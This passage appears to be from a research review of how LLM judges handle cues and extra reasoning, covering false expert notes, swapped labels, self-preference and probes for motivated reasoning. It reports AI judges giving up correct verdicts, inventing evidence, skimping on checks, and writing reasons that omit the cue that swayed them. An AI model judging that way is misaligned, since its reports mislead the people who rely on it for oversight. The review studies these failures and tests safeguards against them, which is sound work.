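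Such examples show that a model can become more committed to a guess as it reasons, but not how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues looked more broadly at GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The model also repeated that answer more often afterwards at high effort. They read this as a sign of confirmation bias.

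The first of those figures is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures the guess's position relative to the length of the reasoning. The model's reasoning on SimpleQA was more than eight times as long at high effort. If the chains that ended in wrong answers lengthened in the same proportion, the guess appeared about three times as many tokens into the reasoning as before. In that case, the model guessed later but spent a much larger share of its reasoning on a guess it already had, which would happen whether it was testing the guess or defending it. The invented documents are better evidence that it was defending the guess.

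Running a model several times had the opposite effect to having it reason for longer. When Zhao and colleagues ran five models 15 times on each question and took the most common answer, all five gave fewer wrong answers than with a single run, mainly because they declined more often. This would be expected if a guess becomes more fixed within a single chain of reasoning, since separate runs don't share invented details. But voting also contributes, because "I don't know" can become the most common answer when the wrong guesses are split among, say, different years.

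### What reasoning can add without new evidence

One explanation for these results is that a model reasoning without new evidence can only elaborate a guess. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical version of it. They consider facts that cannot be inferred from anything else, such as an obscure person's birthday. All that the reasoning contains comes from the model, and the final answer comes from the reasoning, so

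information in the answer ≤ information in the reasoning ≤ information in the model

where "information" means information about the truth. If the model learned nothing about the fact in training, no amount of reasoning will make its answers better than guesses.

For a judge, this limits discrimination but does not fix its threshold for accepting claims. A judge with no information about a set of equally plausible claims will accept the same share of the true ones as of the false ones, so its d′ is zero at any effort level. That share could be 10% or 90%, and longer reasoning could raise or lower it without violating this limit. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that the theory does not predict whether longer reasoning will make their own models attempt more questions. The theory can therefore explain why extra effort often fails to help, but not why the GPT-5.4 models in particular became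 more lenient.

The explanation is also too strong if it treats everything a model cannot immediately recall as unknown. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off, using mostly simple factual questions. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they almost never gave with it off, even in 100 attempts.

Part of this benefit did not depend on what the models wrote. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The extra text apparently let the model do more internal computation, although an older experiment with rows of dots had found no such gain. On these questions, results improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

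The rest of the benefit came from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted a short list of facts from the reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and showed the list to the model with reasoning off. The model recovered most of the improvement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that thinking mainly helps models reach facts they have stored but cannot retrieve directly. A judge could similarly benefit by remembering something that confirms or contradicts the claim.

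This is risky because the model produces these related facts itself. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each chain of reasoning against web searches and found that chains containing invented facts were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Difficult questions could cause both the invented facts and the wrong answers, so the comparison does not prove that the invented facts misled the model. Still, the finding fits the Mylopoulos example, in which the model built its answer on a list it had not seen.

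A true, related fact can also mislead a judge. In another experiment by Davidson and colleagues, judges had to reject false statements about which song held a given place in the US singles chart in a given week. They rejected these statements less often when the song had held that place in a neighbouring week than when the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten. A judge that searches its memory for support may find that the song reached number three but miss that this happened a week later.

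A small amount of reasoning seems to bring most of the benefit. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4% at low effort, while its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Beyond low effort, wrong answers rose again without a comparable gain in correct ones. Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium effort, so even at low effort their judges may already have retrieved most of what they could.

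Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the shortage of evidence was the obstacle. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

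## Telling the judge a verdict in advance

A search tool can supply missing evidence, but a judge that already has the evidence may still interpret it to suit a verdict it favours. This is hard to test when the judge forms the verdict itself, because experimenters can neither see that verdict directly nor choose it. They can instead suggest a verdict by adding a cue, which is a remark or label that favours one verdict but gives no evidence for it. They keep the candidate answer fixed and compare what the judge does with and without the cue.

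If a judge tests the verdict it is told, it should mostly reach the same verdict as before, at least when it can check the work, whereas a judge that defends what it is told should change its verdict and find reasons for the change. But a changed verdict alone does not establish rationalization, because the judge may instead trust whoever told it the verdict.

### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this on judges that could check the work by running code, querying databases, opening files or searching the web. The judges saw everything an AI agent had done and decided whether it had completed its task. The roughly 980 pieces of work came from five datasets covering software repairs, command-line tasks, file management, databases and web research. Automatic checks supplied the right verdicts.

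Each judge first ruled on a piece of work three times without a cue, and the majority ruling counted as its verdict. It then ruled three more times with a cue, which was a note in its instructions that contradicted this verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently determined that it met all the requirements, or that it did not. The note was therefore true only when the judge's original verdict was wrong.

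| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

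Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, yet it gave up nearly 40% of its correct verdicts. If the note had appeared only where Opus was right, its accuracy would have fallen to 47.0%. The rates varied widely between datasets, from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, though the Qwen figure is based on only 47 verdicts.

Every judge gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones. A judge that ignored the evidence would have given up both equally often, so the evidence still had some influence. Wrong verdicts may also have been less stable to begin with.

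A much weaker note came from an unnamed writer who admitted to only skimming the work and thought the agent might or might not have finished. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note.

Brown and colleagues tested which wording mattered by showing Sonnet failed work and a list of seven or nine kinds of error. They measured how far a note moved it towards marking every error as present. Notes that asserted the errors moved it 46 to 65% of the way, while notes that asked it to check for them moved it 22 to 24%. In a further comparison, an assertion from a domain expert had twice the effect of one from another AI judge (80% against 38%). "Definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly". No automatic check established which errors were present, so these figures measure how much the notes influenced Sonnet, not how often it was wrong.

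Some of this deference may have been reasonable. Brown and colleagues describe the note as having no bearing on the correct verdict, but the judges had no way of knowing that. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, as these were, and takes experts to be right 90% of the time. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, the chance that the expert is right is

(0.90 × 0.25) / (0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 0.75

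and the judge should switch. If the judge has found decisive evidence and is 99% sure, the chance falls to about 8%, and it should not. Whether the judges were trusting an expert or defending a conclusion therefore depends on what they had found and what they did with it.

### Three ways of giving in

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three language models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. The panel sorted the failures into three types. In over-trust, the judge gathers much the same evidence as it did without the note and reaches the right conclusion, but then gives the opposite verdict. In hallucination, it invents evidence or a task requirement. In under-investigation, it searches less well and stops at the first sign that the note is right.

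Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's failures and 67% of Sonnet's. Under-investigation made up only 11% of the two Claude judges' failures. The failures of the two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were spread more evenly across the three types.

One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed this again and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work with 70% confidence. This is a poor decision but hardly a rationalization, because the judge openly stated that its own evidence supported passing the work.

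Other cases of over-trust are closer to rationalization. In one, an agent had to identify musical instruments in a museum's collection. It called an erhu a "huqin", the name for the family of fiddles that includes the erhu. The judge looked up this relationship both with and without the note. Without the note, it treated the name as a minor inaccuracy and passed the work in two of three runs. With the note, it called the identification factually incorrect and failed the work in all three. The judge had the same evidence each time but weighed it differently. The share of over-trust therefore does not measure how often the judges rationalized, since it combines such cases with open deference.

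Hallucination is closer to rationalization. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then suggested that the agent had worked in a backup folder and left the real one unchanged. The judge's own checks had already shown that the agent had worked in the folder under evaluation.

In one example of under-investigation, an agent was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but invented a table of 12 and analysed that instead. The note claimed that the agent had succeeded. Without the note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With it, the judge made only 11 calls. It noticed that the data looked like a sample, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete. More checking would have helped here, whereas the judge of the customer records had already checked enough.

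Three people also classified 97 of the failures without seeing the panel's labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel had labeled 26 of the same failures as hallucinations, compared with the people's 9, so its figures overstate how often judges made things up.

The judges in these examples often mentioned the expert, but judges do not always mention a cue that affects them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels dating a response to 2025 made judges more likely to choose it, but their written reasons rarely mentioned the date. Labels naming an expert as the source shifted choices by 18 percentage points, and labels naming an ordinary person shifted them by 7.

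### More turns and more overturned verdicts

If checking protects a judge, the note should do less harm the more the judge investigates. Brown and colleagues correlated the number of turns a judge took (rounds of reasoning and tool use) with whether it gave up a correct verdict. The two Claude judges showed the opposite pattern, giving up correct verdicts more often in runs with more turns (+0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet). GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B gave them up less often in runs with more turns (−0.27 and −0.12).

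Brown and colleagues conclude that asking the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem. This does not follow from the correlation between turns taken and verdicts overturned, because the judges chose how many turns to take. Suppose a judge takes 5 turns on clear cases, where the note overturns 10% of its verdicts, and 15 turns on ambiguous cases, where the note overturns 40%. The note would then overturn a larger share of verdicts when the judge took more turns, even if the extra turns had no effect.

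The influence could also run in the other direction. A judge may take extra turns because its evidence contradicts the expert and it is trying to resolve the conflict. The judge of the customer records found the database evidence clear, but counted the records again to reconcile them with the expert's claim. A further complication is that the datasets differed both in how often the note succeeded and in how much investigation they needed. On two of the five, the experimenters also told judges to stop after 40 tool calls.

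The correlations are also weak. A correlation of 0.23 means that the number of turns accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether a verdict changed. The negative values for the open-weight judges are also poor evidence that longer investigation protects them from the note's influence, since a judge that adopts the note at once will finish in few turns. Testing whether the number of turns affects the verdict would require randomly assigning different turn limits to the same judge on the same work. Until that is done, the results for Opus and Sonnet mainly show that a long investigation does not guarantee an independent verdict.

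### Notes that claimed failure did more damage

On four of the five datasets, Brown and colleagues found that a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. If judges had a particular bias towards approval, the false claim of success should overturn more.

| Type of work | Good work failed after a note claimed failure | Bad work passed after a note claimed success |
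|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

The pattern differed between judges when software repairs, about half of the items, were included. Without them, notes that claimed failure did more damage to all four judges, by 55% to 24% for both Opus and Qwen. Brown and colleagues suggest that software repairs were different because the agent's record usually contained passing tests, which made it harder to persuade a judge not to approve.

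These results count against a bias specific to approval, because the judges could be led to either verdict, and more easily to rejection. One likely reason is that a single fault is enough to justify failing a piece of work, while justifying a pass requires explaining away every defect the judge has seen.

However, the comparison may overstate the difference because it includes only verdicts that were correct without the note. A judge that leans towards approval rejects work mainly when the faults are obvious, and for that reason alone its correct rejections may be harder to overturn than its correct approvals.

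An argument for an answer can also persuade judges to approve it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often on average when a plausible explanation came with the answer. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no larger effect. Of the answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36 to 39% passed once they had an explanation, compared with 10% when the added text gave the answer no support. The 10% indicates how many verdicts change when the prompt changes but the argument does not. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

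### Safeguards against the note

Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on Sonnet. The first was a one-line instruction telling the judge that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The second was a checklist that made the judge cite a specific observation for every requirement. The third was a short guide to careful judging that they distilled from the judge's past runs. The fourth was a second pass that cancelled any failing verdict that cited no specific fault. The note was somewhat more effective in this test than in the main one.

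| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist of cited evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Guide to careful judging | 8% | 13% |
| Review of failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Each safeguard also reduced the number of wrong verdicts that the note corrected. Brown and colleagues emphasize this drawback, but correct verdicts were about three times as common as wrong ones. If a judge is right on 75 of 100 items, the note without any safeguard would turn 13.5 correct verdicts wrong and correct 7.5 wrong ones, a net loss of 6. With the one-line instruction, those numbers would be 3.75 and 3, a net loss of less than 1. With the checklist, the net loss would be about 7, slightly worse than with no safeguard. The balance would be different if the notes came from real reviewers who were usually right.

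Some of the lost corrections were worth keeping. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrected verdicts came from a decisive check that the judge had previously skipped. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the page. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was right. When given a note that the work had failed, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film was missing and correctly failed the work. In another 29% of corrections, the judge deferred to the note and happened to be right, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

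*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Judges overlooked problems in documents because they relied on an incomplete record. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the problems it had led them to miss, but their false alarms also rose to about the level seen without the record.

### Swapped labels and evidence before preference

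A label can suggest a verdict more subtly than the expert's note, which named one. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), the judges compared two summaries of the same document, both written by the same language model. Two people looked at 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The experimenters then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older extraction software.

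Five small models from 2023 and 2024 judged 1,000 pairs in each of five conditions: no labels, labels, the same labels swapped, badges that sounded credible but carried no information, and swapped labels that the experimenters corrected after the judge had ruled.

The judges also used three methods of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict directly, with a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the document or the summaries, and was not allowed to state a preference. It then scored each summary from those notes alone, without changing them, and the scores determined the verdict.

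The table gives the share of verdicts, in percent, for the summary that first carried the language-model label.

| Judge | Direct verdict: no labels | Labels | Labels swapped | Evidence first: no labels | Labels | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
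| Zephyr-7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Labels had a large effect on the direct verdicts, but the judges did not simply follow them. If the judges had preferred whichever summary was labeled as a language model's, swapping the labels should have moved their verdicts to the other summary. Most verdicts stayed the same, and only Gemma and Llama shifted, and only partly. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the swapped-label results inconsistently, in one place as a shift against the misleading labels and in another as anchoring to them. The safest conclusion is that the presence of labels affected the verdicts, for reasons the experiment does not identify.

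The explanations also followed the labels only loosely. The judges rewrote their explanations heavily even when swapping the labels didn't change the verdict, but the wording leaned towards the label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations, 25 to 35% of Llama's and at most 10% of the others'. When the experimenters corrected the swapped labels, judges that gave direct verdicts changed 76 to 85% of those verdicts. Mistral had favoured the same summary under both sets of labels, so its changes seem to reflect a tendency to revise when corrected more than the influence of the labels.

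Judges were still swayed when they reasoned through the criteria. In a separate test, the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text. Verdicts shifted towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when judges gave them directly, and by 9 to 14 when judges first reasoned through each criterion. More criteria may give a judge more ways to justify the choice that the cue suggests.

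With the evidence-first protocol, the padding moved verdicts by at most 2 points and labels hardly mattered, because the judges answered "tie" in 82 to 94% of cases. That was the right answer for these pairs, but it doesn't show whether judges using the protocol could still recognise a better summary. The protocol also helps only if the verdict follows from the notes. Opus and Sonnet usually had the right evidence before they deferred to the expert, and a rule that locked in the evidence would not have stopped them from overriding it.

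### Writing reasons for a verdict that is already there

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, went further and set the verdict in advance. The experiment used LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks and can fill them in any order, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. An experimenter can therefore fill in the verdict and let the model write the justification around it.

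The model received 500 factual claims with evidence and had to mark each as supported or refuted. When it wasn't told a verdict in advance, it was right 86.2% of the time. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before it had finished the justification, even when its instructions put the justification first.

When Devasier imposed the wrong verdict, 44% of the justifications contradicted it and supported the right one. The other 56% defended the wrong verdict. In 37% of all cases the defence contained a logical error, in 13% it contained invented facts, and in 6% it failed in some other way. One claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda. The model wrote that this showed the region had been removed.

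Devasier also delayed the verdict until the model had written a given share of the justification. Accuracy held at 86.6% with a delay of 25%, then fell to 79.2% at 50% and 71.9% at 90%. The model had often begun with the right verdict and abandoned it as errors accumulated in the justification, which is a different failure from defending a first leaning.

The justifications clearly influenced the verdicts. When the model had to choose a verdict to fit justifications it had written for wrong verdicts, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when people had written the justifications. The bad justifications mostly led it to reject claims. It accepted only 17.2% of the true claims but still refuted 73.4% of the false ones.

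These results provide little evidence about long deliberation in ordinary judges. The whole output was 64 tokens long, and the delay changed only the order in which the model filled them in. Some of the loss may have come from forcing the model out of its normal order. Two ordinary models of similar size were almost equally accurate whether they gave the verdict first or last.

### Signs of the outcome before the reasoning starts

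Ordinary models also contain signs of the answer their reasoning will reach. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for these signs in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the question's formatting, or an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn.

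Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, resistant if it keeps its original answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Models switched most often when the hinted answer appeared in their own turn and least often when it appeared in a formatting tag. They resisted most on algebra problems and switched more on common-sense questions.

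The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would switch, using its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They left out responses that mentioned the expert or the tag, so that the remaining reasoning gave no open sign of the hint. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen motivated response higher than a randomly chosen response of another kind. Guessing gives 50%, and the probes reached 65 to 82%, averaged over datasets or kinds of hint.

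Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested the probes on a narrower task, separating motivated from aligned responses. The probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which had read the question, the hint and all of the reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. In one case, Qwen3-8B changed its answer from A to B because of a hidden tag and argued for B without mentioning the tag. The probe flagged this response, but GPT-5 nano did not.

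An AUC of 65 to 82% is well above chance but leaves many outcomes unexplained. In those cases, the reasoning may have determined the answer, or the probe may have missed something. A probe could also succeed by detecting that the model is uncertain about the question, since a hint is more likely to change an uncertain model's answer. Switching would then be predictable even if the model hadn't committed early to the hinted answer.

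Another result suggests that the hint matters most at the start and end of the reasoning. On one set of general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the hinted option in Qwen3-8B with 99% accuracy at the start. Its accuracy fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% at the end. The models answered questions rather than judging answers. Because the hints favoured every option in turn, some motivated responses were improvements.

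### Did reasoning models resist better?

If reasoning helps a judge test a cue, a model trained to reason should resist it better than its ordinary counterpart. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, pairing DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3, the model it was built from. They also tested GPT-4o, which had no explicit reasoning.

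The judges chose the better of two responses in four sets of human preferences, or the right option out of ten in four factual subjects. The experimenters then added either a claim that most people favoured a wrong answer or a statement that made a wrong answer sound authoritative. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each group of four datasets.

| Judge | Majority cue: preferences | Majority cue: facts | Authority cue: preferences | Authority cue: facts |
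|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| Llama 3.3 | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b lost less accuracy than their counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, when told falsely that a majority favoured the worse response, though they still lost a great deal. On factual questions with an authority cue, DeepSeek-R1 lost half as much as DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70b lost more than Llama 3.3. GPT-4o resisted best in both situations without any explicit reasoning, so other differences between models mattered at least as much as reasoning.

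Wang and colleagues also read some of the reasoning. They report that the models first evaluated the answers independently, then noticed the conflict with the majority and gradually changed their criteria until the majority seemed right. The judge that reconsidered how much the name of the erhu mattered behaved in a very similar way.

The smaller differences in the table are not reliable. R1-70b's accuracy in mathematics before any cue was 37% in one experiment and 57% in the other, so chance or the choice of questions could move a score by many points. Authority cues for wrong answers appeared to raise accuracy on some preference data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may have prompted a more careful check, but the same variation in scores could also explain the increase.

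## Judges evaluating their own answers

Developers often have a model check its own work, for example to decide whether an answer needs revision. This puts the model in much the same position as a person who has already taken a side, and people are more critical of their own arguments when they think someone else wrote them. A model that approves its own mistake may be rationalizing its answer. It may also be repeating the mistake because it has the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote the answer.

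These two explanations lead to different predictions. If the judge is defending its work, it should be more lenient toward its own errors than toward equally bad errors by another model, and longer reasoning should give it more arguments for its answer. If it is repeating its mistakes, it should reach the same wrong answer when it solves the problem again without seeing its first attempt, and longer reasoning should help wherever it can work out the right answer.

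### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A judge may usually prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are usually better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two possibilities by using tasks with known answers: maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short Python programs. Each judge compared its own answer with one from each of seven other models, without being told which model wrote which, and could call a tie. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge picked a different winner each time.

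Undeserved self-preference was measured as how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of such maths pairs when it gave its verdict without reasoning. Most of its self-preference was still deserved, since 97% of its votes for itself were correct when exactly one of the two maths answers was right.

The 86% figure probably comes from few cases, because a strong model is rarely wrong where a weaker one is right. It is also an average over the seven opponents. The judge preferred its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

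Chen and colleagues then tested five models with more reasoning. For short reasoning, the same models usually wrote no more than a few hundred tokens before giving a verdict. For long reasoning, the researchers used versions of similar models trained to reason at length on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table averages the five judges' results.

| Task | Own wrong answer preferred: no reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
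|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Code | 52% | 32% | 11% |
| Knowledge questions | 66% | 54% | 49% |

Undeserved self-preference fell at each step for every judge on every task. For Qwen2.5-32B on maths, it fell from 71.0% to 56.2% and then to 34.6%. If reasoning had mainly served to defend the judge's own answer, these figures should have risen. The drop was smallest on knowledge questions, where a judge often has to remember the answer. However, the long-reasoning judges also wrote less on those questions, averaging about 400 to 500 tokens, compared with 800 to 1,500 on maths and code.

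The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is more reliable because the judge and its answers stayed the same. The long-reasoning judges were different models that judged different answers, and the mistakes in those answers may have been easier or harder to spot. The figures would also fall if a judge switched from choosing its own answer to calling a tie, even if it hadn't recognised the right answer. These judges are also now old, dating from 2024 and early 2025.

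### Own errors and other models' errors

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer might have preferred a wrong answer from any model. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, with an added control. The control replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the opposing answer the same. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

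Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of judges' measured preference for their own answers to uncertainty about hard questions, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B compared answers to everyday requests, it gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

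The average hides a trend among the Qwen2.5 judges on the same requests:

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Chance given to its own inferior answers | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges made this mistake less often, but a greater share of the mistakes they did make was specific to their own answers, more than half in the 32-billion-parameter model. Results from one family of models on one dataset can't establish that stronger judges favour themselves more, but they are a reason not to apply the 89.6% figure to today's much larger models.

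Roytburg and colleagues also had judges reason step by step before choosing, and found only limited evidence that this reduced the remaining bias. Their result is compatible with the large drops Chen and colleagues measured. If reasoning makes a judge better at rejecting wrong answers from any source, the judge will choose its own wrong answers less often, but it will still choose them more often than other models' wrong answers, by about the same margin.

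*Verification Mirage* compared how models judged their own wrong answers and those of other models, one answer at a time. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged every wrong answer from all six, giving 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. The judges were not told which model had written an answer and had no record of writing their own.

Some judges accept more answers than others, and some models make more convincing mistakes. The researchers therefore fitted a regression in which the log-odds of acceptance depended on

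judge + author + dataset + self

where the last term applies only if the judge wrote the answer. They also allowed for differences between individual questions and answers. Raising *e* to the power of the self term gives an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the judge wrote the answer.

The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and all six were statistically significant. If a judge accepts another model's wrong answers half the time, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts comparable errors of its own 70% of the time, and a ratio of 8.53 means 90%.

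Another test used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
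| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Three of the judges accounted for most of this difference.

The regression rules out general leniency as the whole explanation, but it can't be used to distinguish a judge defending its answers from one repeating its mistakes. A judge that solves each question again and accepts whatever matches its new answer would also favour its own earlier answers, right or wrong, because it tends to reach the same ones again. The researchers acknowledge that shared blind spots or a familiar style could be responsible.

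The results also may not apply beyond medical images. In a smaller comparison of five models, judges accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones.

### Does the judge recognise its own work?

A judge normally has to recognise its own work in order to defend it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when the researchers disguised the wording. Familiar style therefore explains part of the preference, which gives some support to the idea that judges defend their own work. But judges could still recognise their answers when these expressed different opinions from the others. The researchers concluded that no disguise could completely remove self-preference, because a judge will always favour what it rates as correct.

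*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested the opposite change by telling the judges which model wrote each answer. The judges ranked several models' answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

Knowing which answer was theirs slightly weakened the judges' preference for it, by about 8%. It should have strengthened the preference if they were protecting their own work. The preference seems to come mostly from the answer's content, such as which facts it includes and what it treats as important, and a model is likely to apply the same priorities when it judges as when it writes.

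### First answers that survive full reasoning

A model can also keep the answer it had before it started reasoning. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had two Qwen3 models answer questions directly and then with full reasoning, and counted how many of the initially wrong answers did not change.

| Test | Qwen3-8B: wrong at first | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning | Qwen3-Next-80B: wrong at first | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning |
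|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 52% | 26% | 41% | 32% |
| Implicit clues (DetectBench) | 44% | 36% | 39% | 35% |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 42% | 62% | 38% | 59% |

Part of the difference between tests comes from the number of options. A model that guessed again at random would repeat a wrong answer a third of the time with three options, as in some MuSR questions, and a tenth of the time with ten, as in many MMLU-Pro questions. The models repeated their errors more often than that, which could be because a first impression steered their reasoning or because they made the same mistake twice for the same reason.

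Reasoning still helped overall. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 48% to 71% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 58% to 60% on MuSR.

Shen and Yao then looked at questions on which Qwen3-8B's final answer differed from the one it was already confident in partway through its reasoning. They showed the model both answers, without saying which was which, and had it choose. It chose the final answer in 97.7% of cases on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro.

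When only the earlier answer was right, the model almost never chose it. The percentages Shen and Yao report work out to none of 18 cases on MuSR and one of 15 on MMLU-Pro. These samples are small, but the model was almost completely confident in its wrong choices.

This bias towards the later answer is different from defending a first position, which would have favoured the earlier one. It also appears when models judge work that isn't their own. Three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, read the reasoning behind both answers and voted. Their majority chose the later answer in 93.0% of cases on MuSR and 91.8% on MMLU-Pro.

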